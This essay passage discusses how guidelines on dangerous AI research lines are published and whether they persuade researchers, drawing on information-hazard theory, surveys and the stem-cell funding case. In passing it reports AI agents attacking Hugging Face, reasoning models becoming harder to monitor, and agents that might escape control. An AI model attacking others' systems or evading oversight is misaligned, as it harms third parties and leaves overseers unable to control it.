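The strictest view is that almost all ideas about AI should stay among trusted safety researchers. Capabilities researchers are more numerous and have far more money, so they are likely to make better use of any published idea. Labeling an idea dangerous doesn't help, because the label still shows readers which ideas are powerful. Applied consistently, this view would rule out publishing any list of dangerous lines of research. Its supporters accept that secrecy would make safety research harder but think that openness is worse.

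A less strict test compares what a result does for safety with what it does for capabilities. In the earlier invented example, where a danger arrives before the protection against it, the dangerous line gets 20 units of research a year and protection gets 6. Suppose a paper adds s units to protection and c units to the danger. The protection then arrives s/6 years sooner and the danger c/20 years sooner, so publishing shortens the unprotected period if:

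s / c > 6 / 20

A paper that adds 3 units to protection and 5 to the danger passes this test, because it brings protection forward by six months and the danger by three, shortening the unprotected period by three months. If the same paper added only 1 unit to protection, it would fail, because the unprotected period would grow by a month.

The test sets a low standard because it compares a paper with a field that does mostly dangerous work. A safety group whose papers usually do much better than 6 to 20 may have good reason to withhold one that barely passes, since the group's later work might close the gap before the danger arrives. The test also requires estimates of s and c, which are as hard to make as any other judgement about a line of research.

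In 2023, other alignment researchers argued for sharing much more information about what language models can do, including how well they work as agents. Developers who underestimate their systems are likely to take too few precautions, and governments tend to act only when they see dangerous capabilities. People inside AI companies already know roughly what their models can do, so published tests mostly inform outsiders. Even if the tests attract investment, some of it may go into easy improvements that people would otherwise have made later and all at once.

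Part of this case was that language model agents seemed unusually safe because they worked in steps that people could read. Others doubted that developers would keep building them that way, and they have been partly right. Companies now train reasoning models extensively with rewards, and OpenAI has reported that its latest model is harder to monitor. The argument for public understanding has held up better, since outsiders would have known much less about that decline without OpenAI's published measurements. Such measurements also show that developers can disclose what a system does without revealing how to build it.

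### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each release a piece of information, it may come out even if most of them think it should stay private. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this can lead to too many disclosures even when everyone is altruistic.

In their model, each person estimates how much good a disclosure would do and releases the information if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. If the disclosure would actually do harm, and each person has a probability p of mistakenly thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one of N people releases it is:

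P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value of the disclosure is −1 and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the disclosure worthwhile. Since any one of them can release the information, the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, and the chance of release rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

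The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce a more powerful explosion than any before, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His motives were good, and other scientists who saw the same possibility may have kept quiet for similar reasons.

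The unilateralist's curse affects both who publishes a guideline and who ignores it. If several groups draw up lists of dangerous research lines, the one least worried about information hazards will probably publish first. Researchers who ignore a guideline can also sincerely believe that a line is safe. If ten laboratories each decide for themselves, one may well pursue a line that the other nine have correctly rejected.

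Bostrom and colleagues proposed three remedies. One is for people to share their evidence and reasoning, though in this case sharing may itself spread the hazard. Another is for each person to require a higher estimate of the information's value before releasing it alone. In one version of the model, four people get the best results if each acts only when her estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. The higher threshold cuts the chance of releasing information worth −1 from about 50 to 9 per cent, while information worth +1 is still released 94 per cent of the time.

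The third remedy is to defer to a group, through a vote, a law or an established custom. If five people decide separately, information worth −1 is released 58 per cent of the time, compared with only 3 per cent if they follow a majority vote. Biologists used a collective procedure in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety at Asilomar.

Giving everyone a veto would block too many useful disclosures. If all five people have to agree to a disclosure worth +1, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time. A committee that lets any cautious member strike a line from a guideline could therefore leave out warnings that people need.

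The model assumes that people make independent errors. Safety researchers who read the same forums and work for the same few organisations probably make similar mistakes. This weakens the curse but also makes voting a less reliable way to counter it.

Another objection is that, historically, dissidents who defied their peers have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues conceded this, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the concession as evidence against their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successful dissidents may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that more independence was an improvement. Modern science rewards originality, so scientists may need less encouragement to act alone. The objection is a good reason to protect people who reveal wrongdoing, but a weaker reason to leave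 the release of dangerous methods to individual judgement.

### Forms of release

Writers can reduce what a guideline reveals without keeping it entirely secret. The following table extends the invented example to different forms of release:

| Form of release | Leavers | Newcomers | Change in the dangerous line, half of leavers replaced | Change, all leavers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of dangerous lines, with reasons | 30 | 10 | −5 | +10 |
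| Public list of favoured lines only | 10 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Private circulation | 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Private circulation, then a leak | 6 | 15 | +12 | +15 |

With these numbers, a guideline that names only the favoured lines of research shrinks the dangerous line as much as one that names the dangerous line, and it doesn't backfire if companies replace everyone who leaves. This depends on how many people the positive list persuades to leave. If it persuaded only 4, the dangerous line would shrink by only 2.

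A list of favoured lines of research is hard to use as a guide to dangerous ones. An expert can see what is missing, but a line may be absent because it is dangerous, dull, or already well funded. The Singapore consensus mostly takes this form, since it recommends directions for safety research without ranking the most dangerous kinds of capabilities research. The disadvantage is that researchers who unknowingly work on a dangerous line get no warning.

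As a compromise, a guideline can give reasons without methods. It might explain that a kind of training could make models' plans unreadable, but leave out the settings that make the training work. The reason persuades researchers to leave that work, while the settings mostly help those who want to continue. Writers can also describe a broad category instead of its most promising member. American policy on biological research already uses a published list of seven types of experiment that cause concern. However, Lewis and colleagues warn that experiments outside such a list can also produce hazardous information. Broader categories are also less useful to researchers choosing a project.

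Sometimes explaining why a line of research is dangerous also reveals how to pursue it. If the danger is that two familiar techniques become much more powerful together, anyone who reads the explanation knows to combine them. In that case, it makes more sense to circulate the warning privately. Frontier AI research is concentrated in a few companies, so a private warning could still reach most of the people who matter. But those companies compete, and the warning could give a recipient an advantage over rivals who did not receive it.

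Private warnings can also leak, and attempts to suppress them tend to attract attention. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. Some of the supposed secrets had already appeared in an encyclopedia, and many people took the attempt as a sign that the article was at least partly right.

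Secrecy is particularly likely to fail when it comes late. In 2011, a Dutch virologist told a conference that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. A US government advisory board then recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one by another team. The long public dispute that followed drew far more attention to the work. Lewis and colleagues advise assessing such hazards before the research begins.

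Staged release means publishing in steps and watching what happens after each. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, at first withholding the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that the delay was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November, so the staged release delayed public access by months at most. People can now download far more capable models for free.

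If a guideline were released in stages, the months between them would have to serve some purpose. Funders might receive it first and set up grants for safer work, so that researchers can apply for them when the public version appears. The first public version could name only broad categories, with later ones adding detail if the early response was good. The writers can stop at any stage, but they can't take back what they have already published. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues consider this asymmetry a reason for caution when the effects are very uncertain.

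They also recommended that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and use a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before they publish research or share a model. Researchers could store sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date. They could then prove later that they had made a discovery first, so they would have less reason to rush to publish.

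### What secrecy costs

Other researchers can't correct a judgement they haven't seen. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon. This also made it harder for other laboratories to develop a treatment. When some of those laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues take the case as a sign that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

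Someone writing a secret guideline could also misjudge a line of research, and the specialists best able to notice would be the ones deliberately not told. Critch published the assumption behind his low score for robustness research, so readers could challenge it. If he had shared it only with funders, the research might have lost funding because of a mistake.

Secrecy about AI systems also hampers safety research. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* found that outside researchers had dropped some projects because they lacked access to suitable models. Others could draw only limited conclusions because they didn't know how a model had been built or trained. A partial remedy is structured access, in which a company lets approved researchers study a model but controls what they can do with it.

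Trust is harder to repair. If leading AI companies privately agreed which research to avoid, outsiders could not tell whether they were preventing a disaster or protecting their products from competition. Outsiders would have reason to be suspicious even if the companies were sincere. An auditor who could read the full reasoning and publish an opinion on it might help, as long as the companies did not choose the auditor.

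Concealed reasons are also unlikely to persuade anyone. A researcher who has spent ten years on a method won't abandon it because a committee says it is dangerous for reasons she isn't allowed to know. Even if she obeys, she can't apply the reasoning to the next method, which the committee may never have considered. These drawbacks may be acceptable when the guideline covers an obscure line of research that someone could pursue cheaply and use to do great harm. But a secret guideline about research that large companies already advertise to investors would have the same drawbacks and hide almost nothing.

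## How researchers are persuaded to change direction

Even a guideline that gives its reasons openly may leave its readers where they are. Before a researcher moves to another line of research on a guideline's advice, she usually has to hold four beliefs:

1. The risk is real. Advanced AI could do severe harm, and soon enough to matter to her.
2. Her line adds to it. The danger comes partly from the kind of work she does, not only from other people's.
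3. Her choice matters. If she leaves, the old line will slow down or the new one will gain from her.
4. She has an acceptable alternative. Another line would pay her, use her skills and interest her.

A researcher can hold some of these beliefs without the others. A specialist in image recognition may fear language models but see no danger in her own work. A researcher at a large company may admit that his work is dangerous but expect the company to replace him within a month. Suppose that half of all researchers hold the first belief, half of those also hold the second, and so on. About 6 per cent then hold all four. If everyone were persuaded that the risk is real and the other proportions stayed the same, that share would rise only to 12.5 per cent.

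### Why switching asks for less

A researcher can agree to switch lines while being much less worried than someone who quits. Let w be what she would give up to get out of work that she knew to be seriously dangerous, and c what the move would cost her. Moving is worthwhile for her if:

d₁ − d₂ > c / w

Here d₁ is the probability the researcher gives to her present line of work being seriously dangerous, and d₂ is the same probability for the work she would do instead. Suppose she would give up five years' pay to avoid work she knew was seriously dangerous. If leaving AI costs her two years' pay, she has to think her present line is more than 40 per cent likely to be dangerous before she would leave, since d₂ is zero. If changing topic within the same company costs her three months' pay, she would switch if d₁ exceeded d₂ by just over 5 percentage points.

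A request to switch also requires a researcher to compare two lines of research. If she gives her present line a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and the recommended one 8 per cent, she will stay, even if she fully accepts the guideline's account of the risk. If she gives them 60 and 58 per cent, she has good reason to quit but still no reason to switch. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining (the first stage of training a language model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing recklessly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Someone that worried may find a different kind of capabilities research just as unacceptable.

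The alternative work also needs room for newcomers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that admission is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Universities pay much less than AI companies, with the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A guideline that recommends another line of capabilities research avoids part of this problem, because the researcher's employer may keep paying her.

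Some advocates of steering expect capabilities researchers to be much more willing to build tools instead of agents than to move into safety research. One version of their advice was to move from reinforcement learning to language models, which seemed easier to control. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents, so a researcher who took the advice may now be working on what she meant to avoid, and might reasonably be harder to persuade again.

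### What researchers believe about the risk

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's future since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

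In one question, researchers estimated how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the average was about 18 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

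These figures are too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply. If only 25 per cent of the people who didn't reply would have given a probability of 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. In the 2023 round, most of the groups that the organisers compared replied at similar rates. That makes bias from differences between groups less of a concern, but worried people could still have been more likely to reply within each group.

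Staff at frontier companies, the people whom a guideline most needs to reach, are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on. Some have publicly given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, including more than 10 per cent within a decade from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who volunteer such numbers are not a random sample of their colleagues, and estimates with different conditions and deadlines can't be averaged.

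Small changes in wording also produce very different answers. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. If a guideline relies on one striking number from such a survey, readers can counter it with another.

Researchers who believe in the risk do not necessarily want slower development. AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic, and 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. If the same people answered this question and the one about catastrophe, at least a third of those who gave catastrophe a probability of 10 per cent or more did not choose a slower pace. They may be receptive to steering. Many more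 respondents, 72 per cent, supported more safety research, but they may not want to do it themselves.

The same researchers worried more about familiar harms than about AI with aims of its own. When AI Impacts asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. A guideline that mentions only extinction will therefore leave out reasons that many more researchers already accept.

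Two newer reports suggest that support for slowing down may have grown, although the evidence is thin. In October 2026, the technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and almost 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. A month later, Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The second figure includes people who want to stop, and both reports may describe the same poll, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

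### Whether their own work is part of the problem

Researchers who accept the general risk can still disagree about which work causes it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, chosen partly for the diversity of their views. They disagreed about the risks of AI that improves itself, when it might arrive and whether it is possible at all. In the Cybernews poll, 26 per cent thought that AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, while 35 per cent expected this to take between 3 and 25 years. A guideline on automating AI research therefore needs an argument specific to that work, because general worry about AI may not carry over to it.

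Many researchers also doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. In 2024 and 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened 24 experienced researchers to study 17 topics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community and received 475 responses. AAAI (2025) reports that 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and that about a fifth were students.

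*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents in that survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who hold this view may think that a guideline about the dangers of AGI is meant for a later generation. Systems have improved greatly since the survey, which is from early 2025, but the doubt remains. In the Cybernews poll, 22 per cent of researchers thought that AGI already existed, while 52 per cent thought that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Writers of guidelines can avoid this disagreement by basing their advice on what a system can do, without claiming that it is close to AGI.

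Researchers can easily lose the third belief, that their own choice matters, because so many people in the field share the responsibility. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study conducted in late 2025, 272 AI experts judged who was most responsible for dealing with 24 risks. They placed the highest responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. A researcher at one of those developers could take this as a call to act, or as a reason to leave the matter to her managers and the government.

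People who share a belief in the risk can also make very different choices. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade acknowledges that the interviews over-represent safety teams, so they are better evidence of how such people reason than of how common each choice is.

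A guideline can strengthen the third belief by recommending that people act together. One researcher who declines a project may achieve nothing, but a manager has to respond when a whole team proposes a different one. More than 1,250 researchers acted together publicly in 2026 by signing an open letter on pacing AI, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

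### Agreement that costs nothing

Surveys about good practice often find much more agreement than surveys about risk. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 92 leading experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society 50 statements about what those companies should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. For several practices, 98 per cent agreed somewhat or strongly. These included assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders audit models, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

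The result shows that certain checks on AI were not controversial among respondents. It is weaker evidence of a consensus in the field, because GovAI chose whom to invite and 41 of the people it invited did not reply. An average can also hide opposition. On a scale from −2 to +2, if 30 people strongly agree with a statement and 21 strongly disagree, the average is still about +0.35. Such a split can't have occurred on the practices that almost everyone supported, but it could have occurred on others.

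More importantly, the experts did not have to choose between the statements or give anything up for them. A researcher can sincerely support outside audits and still oppose an audit that would delay her own project by three months. Companies can also adopt the practices with near-unanimous support, such as assessing risks and hiring red teams, while building exactly what they had planned. Agreement with these practices is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would drop a line of research.

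The same problem affects another result from the AAAI survey. When asked to choose, 77 per cent of respondents gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly. This is weaker evidence of support for steering than it looks, because hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance, and a researcher who thinks her own work already strikes a good one can choose the first answer without intending to change anything.

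A better survey would describe two real projects and ask researchers which they would join if the safer one paid 10 per cent less, took six months longer or made a publication less likely. By varying these disadvantages, the organisers could find the point at which people stop choosing the safer project. The answers would still only be predictions, but they would test the fourth belief as well as the first.

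### What changes minds

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT made the subject familiar, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences and found the other 5 through recommendations. The interviews covered the alignment problem, the argument that AI systems will tend to preserve themselves and gain power, and the researchers' interest in working on alignment.

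Many objections came from researchers who thought ordinary practice would deal with the problem. Some expected the field to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI, or expected testing to catch faults before release. Others thought developers would not give a system a dangerous objective, that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that people have alignment problems too. The group was split on the argument about self-preservation and power. A guideline for such readers would do better to show where testing fails than to repeat that failure would be terrible.

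Five to six months later, 51 per cent reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a large effect for one conversation, but the figure relies on people's own accounts of why they changed their minds, and there was no comparison group. Changing researchers' beliefs is also only the first step towards changing a research programme. Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred material aimed at their field, which usually came from people within it.

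Some researchers may not know the arguments. The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts in which only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the technical term for the argument about self-preservation and power. Yet 78 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of those who were concerned must have had other reasons. Some respondents may also have known the idea without knowing the term, and in Gates's interviews many people remained unconvinced after hearing it explained.

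Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who feared that calls for regulation would turn AI researchers against people worried about safety, has given advice on how to approach those researchers. He describes a campaigner who accuses a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse and demands that he join the opposition to progress. The researcher tells the campaigner to leave him alone. Worse, he now believes he has heard the case and thinks it is stupid, so he will probably dismiss a better version later.

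Byrnes recommends treating capabilities researchers as "future allies" by starting from what they already know, explaining patiently and arguing in good faith. He would be more direct only with someone who already accepts the danger. He would like the leading AGI researchers to stop, at least until safety research has advanced, and thinks good teaching and more rigorous arguments are the best way to persuade them. He acknowledges that some reasonable people have studied all the arguments and still put the probability of catastrophe below 10 per cent.

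A hypothetical example shows how a crude argument can reduce the number of researchers who are persuaded. Suppose a careful argument would persuade 200 of 1,000 researchers. If a crude one reaches them first, persuades 50, and makes the other 950 half as likely to accept the careful one, the careful one will persuade only 95, for a total of 145. Anyone who counted only the first 50 would think the crude argument had succeeded. Byrnes doesn't measure this effect, though, and if the crude argument made only a few people more resistant, publishing it early could still be worthwhile.

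His approach is also slow. At ten hours of conversation each, persuading 1,000 researchers would take five to six years of one person's working time, and 10,000 would take more than fifty. Some advocates of outreach think that fewer than 1,000 people produce most progress in general capabilities, which would make personal conversations feasible. Critics answer that prominent researchers have already spent many hours debating the risks without changing their minds, and that an organised campaign of private conversations could seem strange or manipulative. Publishing a guideline takes less effort and is more open, but it provides no way to find out which of the four beliefs a reader lacks.

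Timing may matter as much as the argument. Researchers could be more receptive after an accident or a surprising advance provides a recent example of a risk that had seemed theoretical. Guideline writers can prepare by working out their recommendations beforehand, so that they don't have to write in a hurry. The example still has to support the advice. OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face is good evidence for caution about autonomous agents, but not against every line of capabilities research.

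### Who should write a guideline

Readers also consider who is giving the advice. AI companies know the most about frontier systems, but they also decide what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. A company can also benefit from warning about danger if it then presents itself as the responsible developer that must build advanced AI first.

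Outside critics have fewer products to protect, but they have ties too. Much of the funding for independent safety research comes from a small group of donors connected with effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Many nonprofit researchers have worked at AI companies or have close friends there. These ties don't make their advice wrong, but people who share donors, friends and assumptions can mistake agreement among themselves for independent confirmation.

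Academics have sometimes been suspicious for other reasons. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models work, compared it to being suspicious of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". The safety field also does much of its debating on its own forums. David Krueger, who wrote the ARCHES report with Andrew Critch, has listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. A guideline has to reach beyond those forums, because its most important readers are people its authors don't already work with.

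Learned societies can reach those readers. They have members on many sides of the debate, and peer review gives their research some of the trust that people place in science. But their members are mostly academics, and a society that waits for consensus may never name a dangerous line of research. Consulting people also does not commit them to the result. The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research body, held discussions with AI researchers before publishing *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025). The paper states that its ideas are the authors' own and not those of the people consulted.

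A warning is most informative when its author would probably not have given it if the line were harmless. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | dangerous) / P(warning | harmless)

The following figures are invented, and the reader starts by thinking the line 50 per cent likely to be dangerous:

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if dangerous (%) | Chance of warning if harmless (%) | Reader's belief afterwards (%) |
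|---|---|---|---|
| A company, about a rival's method | 80 | 60 | 57 |
| A critic who warns about almost everything | 95 | 80 | 54 |
| A company, about its own product | 30 | 2 | 94 |
| A learned society that rarely warns | 20 | 2 | 91 |

A company that warns about its own product is the most convincing, but in this example it gives no warning about 70 per cent of dangerous lines of research. The learned society misses 80 per cent. Readers who listened only to the most credible authors would hear too few warnings. A mixed group can do better if company staff supply technical knowledge, critics propose lines that the companies would leave out, and academics check the evidence. Listing each author's employer and funders beside their name also helps. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind went further in her Palisade interview, encouraging viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

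### Whether authors may understate their fears

Guideline writers who think AI could kill everyone have an obvious reason to use milder language. Many readers care more about misinformation than extinction, and some stop reading when a text sounds like science fiction. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies already "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear. This is one former employee's account, but not everyone in the industry has been so guarded. Hubinger stated his fear of human extinction publicly while still working at Anthropic.

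Authors can choose which reasons to emphasise without being dishonest. Suppose a guideline's authors advise software engineers against giving agents unrestricted access to company files, because agents make expensive mistakes and might one day escape control. If the mistakes alone would justify the advice, the guideline can reasonably leave out the risk of losing control. The omission becomes misleading if the advice depends on that risk, because readers would then be weighing an argument that the authors themselves don't find sufficient.

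Understating the danger can also defeat the purpose of the advice. A researcher who hears only about misinformation will give up less to avoid it than to avoid a catastrophe, so she may reject a demanding change that she would have accepted after hearing the full argument. She may also choose the wrong alternative, since work that reduces misinformation may do nothing about the danger the authors really fear.

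The deception is also likely to come out. People who write guidelines have usually written or spoken about AI elsewhere, and former colleagues may describe what they used to say in private. Readers who discover a hidden motive could doubt even the accurate technical claims. Advocates of understatement can reply that no text states everything its authors believe, and that a frightening preface may lose more readers than a later discovery would. That reply is stronger for a short recommendation with an ordinary justification than for one that asks people to abandon their life's work.

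Authors who disagree can publish the disagreement. For example, a guideline could state that its authors' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 1 to 50 per cent, then mark which recommendations they all support and which make sense only at the higher estimates. A sceptical reader could follow the first set without accepting those higher estimates. Publishing the range would also stop the most worried authors from presenting their own estimate as the group's, which could put readers off as much as hiding that estimate would.

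## Whether researchers follow such recommendations

A researcher can accept every argument in a guideline and still not change their work. Surveys can't measure how often this happens, because agreeing with a statement takes no effort. Better evidence comes from cases where someone changed researchers' funding, instructions or rules and then observed what the researchers did. Little of this evidence concerns AI capabilities research, and the best of it comes from medicine and biology.

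### What it costs to move a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of American medical research, mostly let scientists propose their own topics, but they also set aside money for topics they want studied and invite applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how willing scientists are to change direction in exchange for resources.

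Scientists mostly applied for money to study topics close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the new topic had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Larger sums also attracted more applicants, but money mattered much less than similarity.

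Myers estimated the cost of changing a scientist's research direction in a 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A change of one standard deviation, which he considered small, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The starting sum was therefore about $330,000 a year. If the cost were the same for everyone, moving 100 scientists this far would take an extra $100 million a year. The published version's abstract gives no figure but still describes switching costs as large.

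Targeted funding may more than make up for its extra cost, because Myers found that more productive scientists pursued these grants. But he didn't study what work the applicants gave up. A scientist who wins a targeted grant can keep an old project going with other funds, so paying for protective research doesn't necessarily reduce dangerous research.

Getting AI researchers to change topics may cost less than getting biologists to, because biologists have animals, equipment and trained staff tied to one topic, while much of an AI researcher's equipment is general-purpose computing. But a public funder has to compete with what AI companies pay. In either field, researchers will probably follow a guideline more often if it recommends work similar to the work it warns against. Someone who trains programming agents could learn to test them for dangerous behaviour much sooner than she could become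 a decision theorist.

Funders can also influence how people work. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how a hypothetical grant would change their research strategy, and varied the grant's terms at random. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made them less concerned with speed, which suggests that much of the hurry in science comes from competition for resources. A funder who wants academics to slow down and check their work could therefore offer longer and larger grants. However, the researchers were only predicting their own behavior, and companies compete for customers as well as funding.

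### The American limits on stem-cell research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced limits on federal funding for research with human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining these cells destroys an embryo. Federal money could support work on cell lines that already existed, but not the creation or study of new ones. Scientists could still use private, state or local money for new lines, as long as they did that work in separate laboratories from their federally funded research.

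Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because the work took time and resources away from other things. To find out how common this was, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited 16 important early papers on stem cells. They compared American citations with foreign ones, and did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields had breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, but the limits applied only to stem cells.

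In simplified form, the comparison is:

effect = (US stem-cell growth / foreign stem-cell growth) / (US RNA growth / foreign RNA growth)

Growth here means citations after the policy divided by citations before it. Suppose American citations to the stem-cell papers rise from 100 to 120 while foreign citations rise from 100 to 300. American growth is then 0.4 times foreign growth. If American citations to the RNA interference papers rise from 100 to 400 and foreign ones from 100 to 500, the ratio is 0.8. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives an effect of 0.5, which means American stem-cell research is at half the expected level, even though it has grown.

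Furman and colleagues found that American output was 51 per cent behind in 2001 and 59 per cent behind in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 they could no longer distinguish it from zero. State funding can't explain much of the recovery, because little of the money had arrived when the recovery began.

Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. The best-connected scientists had found other money or other countries to work in. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

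The limits also seem to have steered researchers poorly. The American share of research on adult and animal stem cells began to fall in 2003, when it should have grown if the scientists who held back had moved to that work. American output had already dropped in 2001, before many papers written under the new rules could have appeared, and Furman and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the policy may have discouraged research as much as the policy itself. Their method would also miss anyone who moved to an entirely new field.

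The case is a hard test because many scientists disagreed with the reason for the limits, found the field exciting and had other funding. All three are true of frontier AI research to a greater degree. Public funders also have little influence over AI companies, where the managers who allocate computing power play the comparable role.

### Codes and principles without money behind them

A guideline normally offers its readers no money. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to test whether a written code alone changes decisions. The code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society.

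Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. A random half learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture was based on the society's code, read a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, which involved matters such as collecting users' data, reporting a problem and being honest with a customer. Most of the situations were adapted from questions that programmers had posted online.

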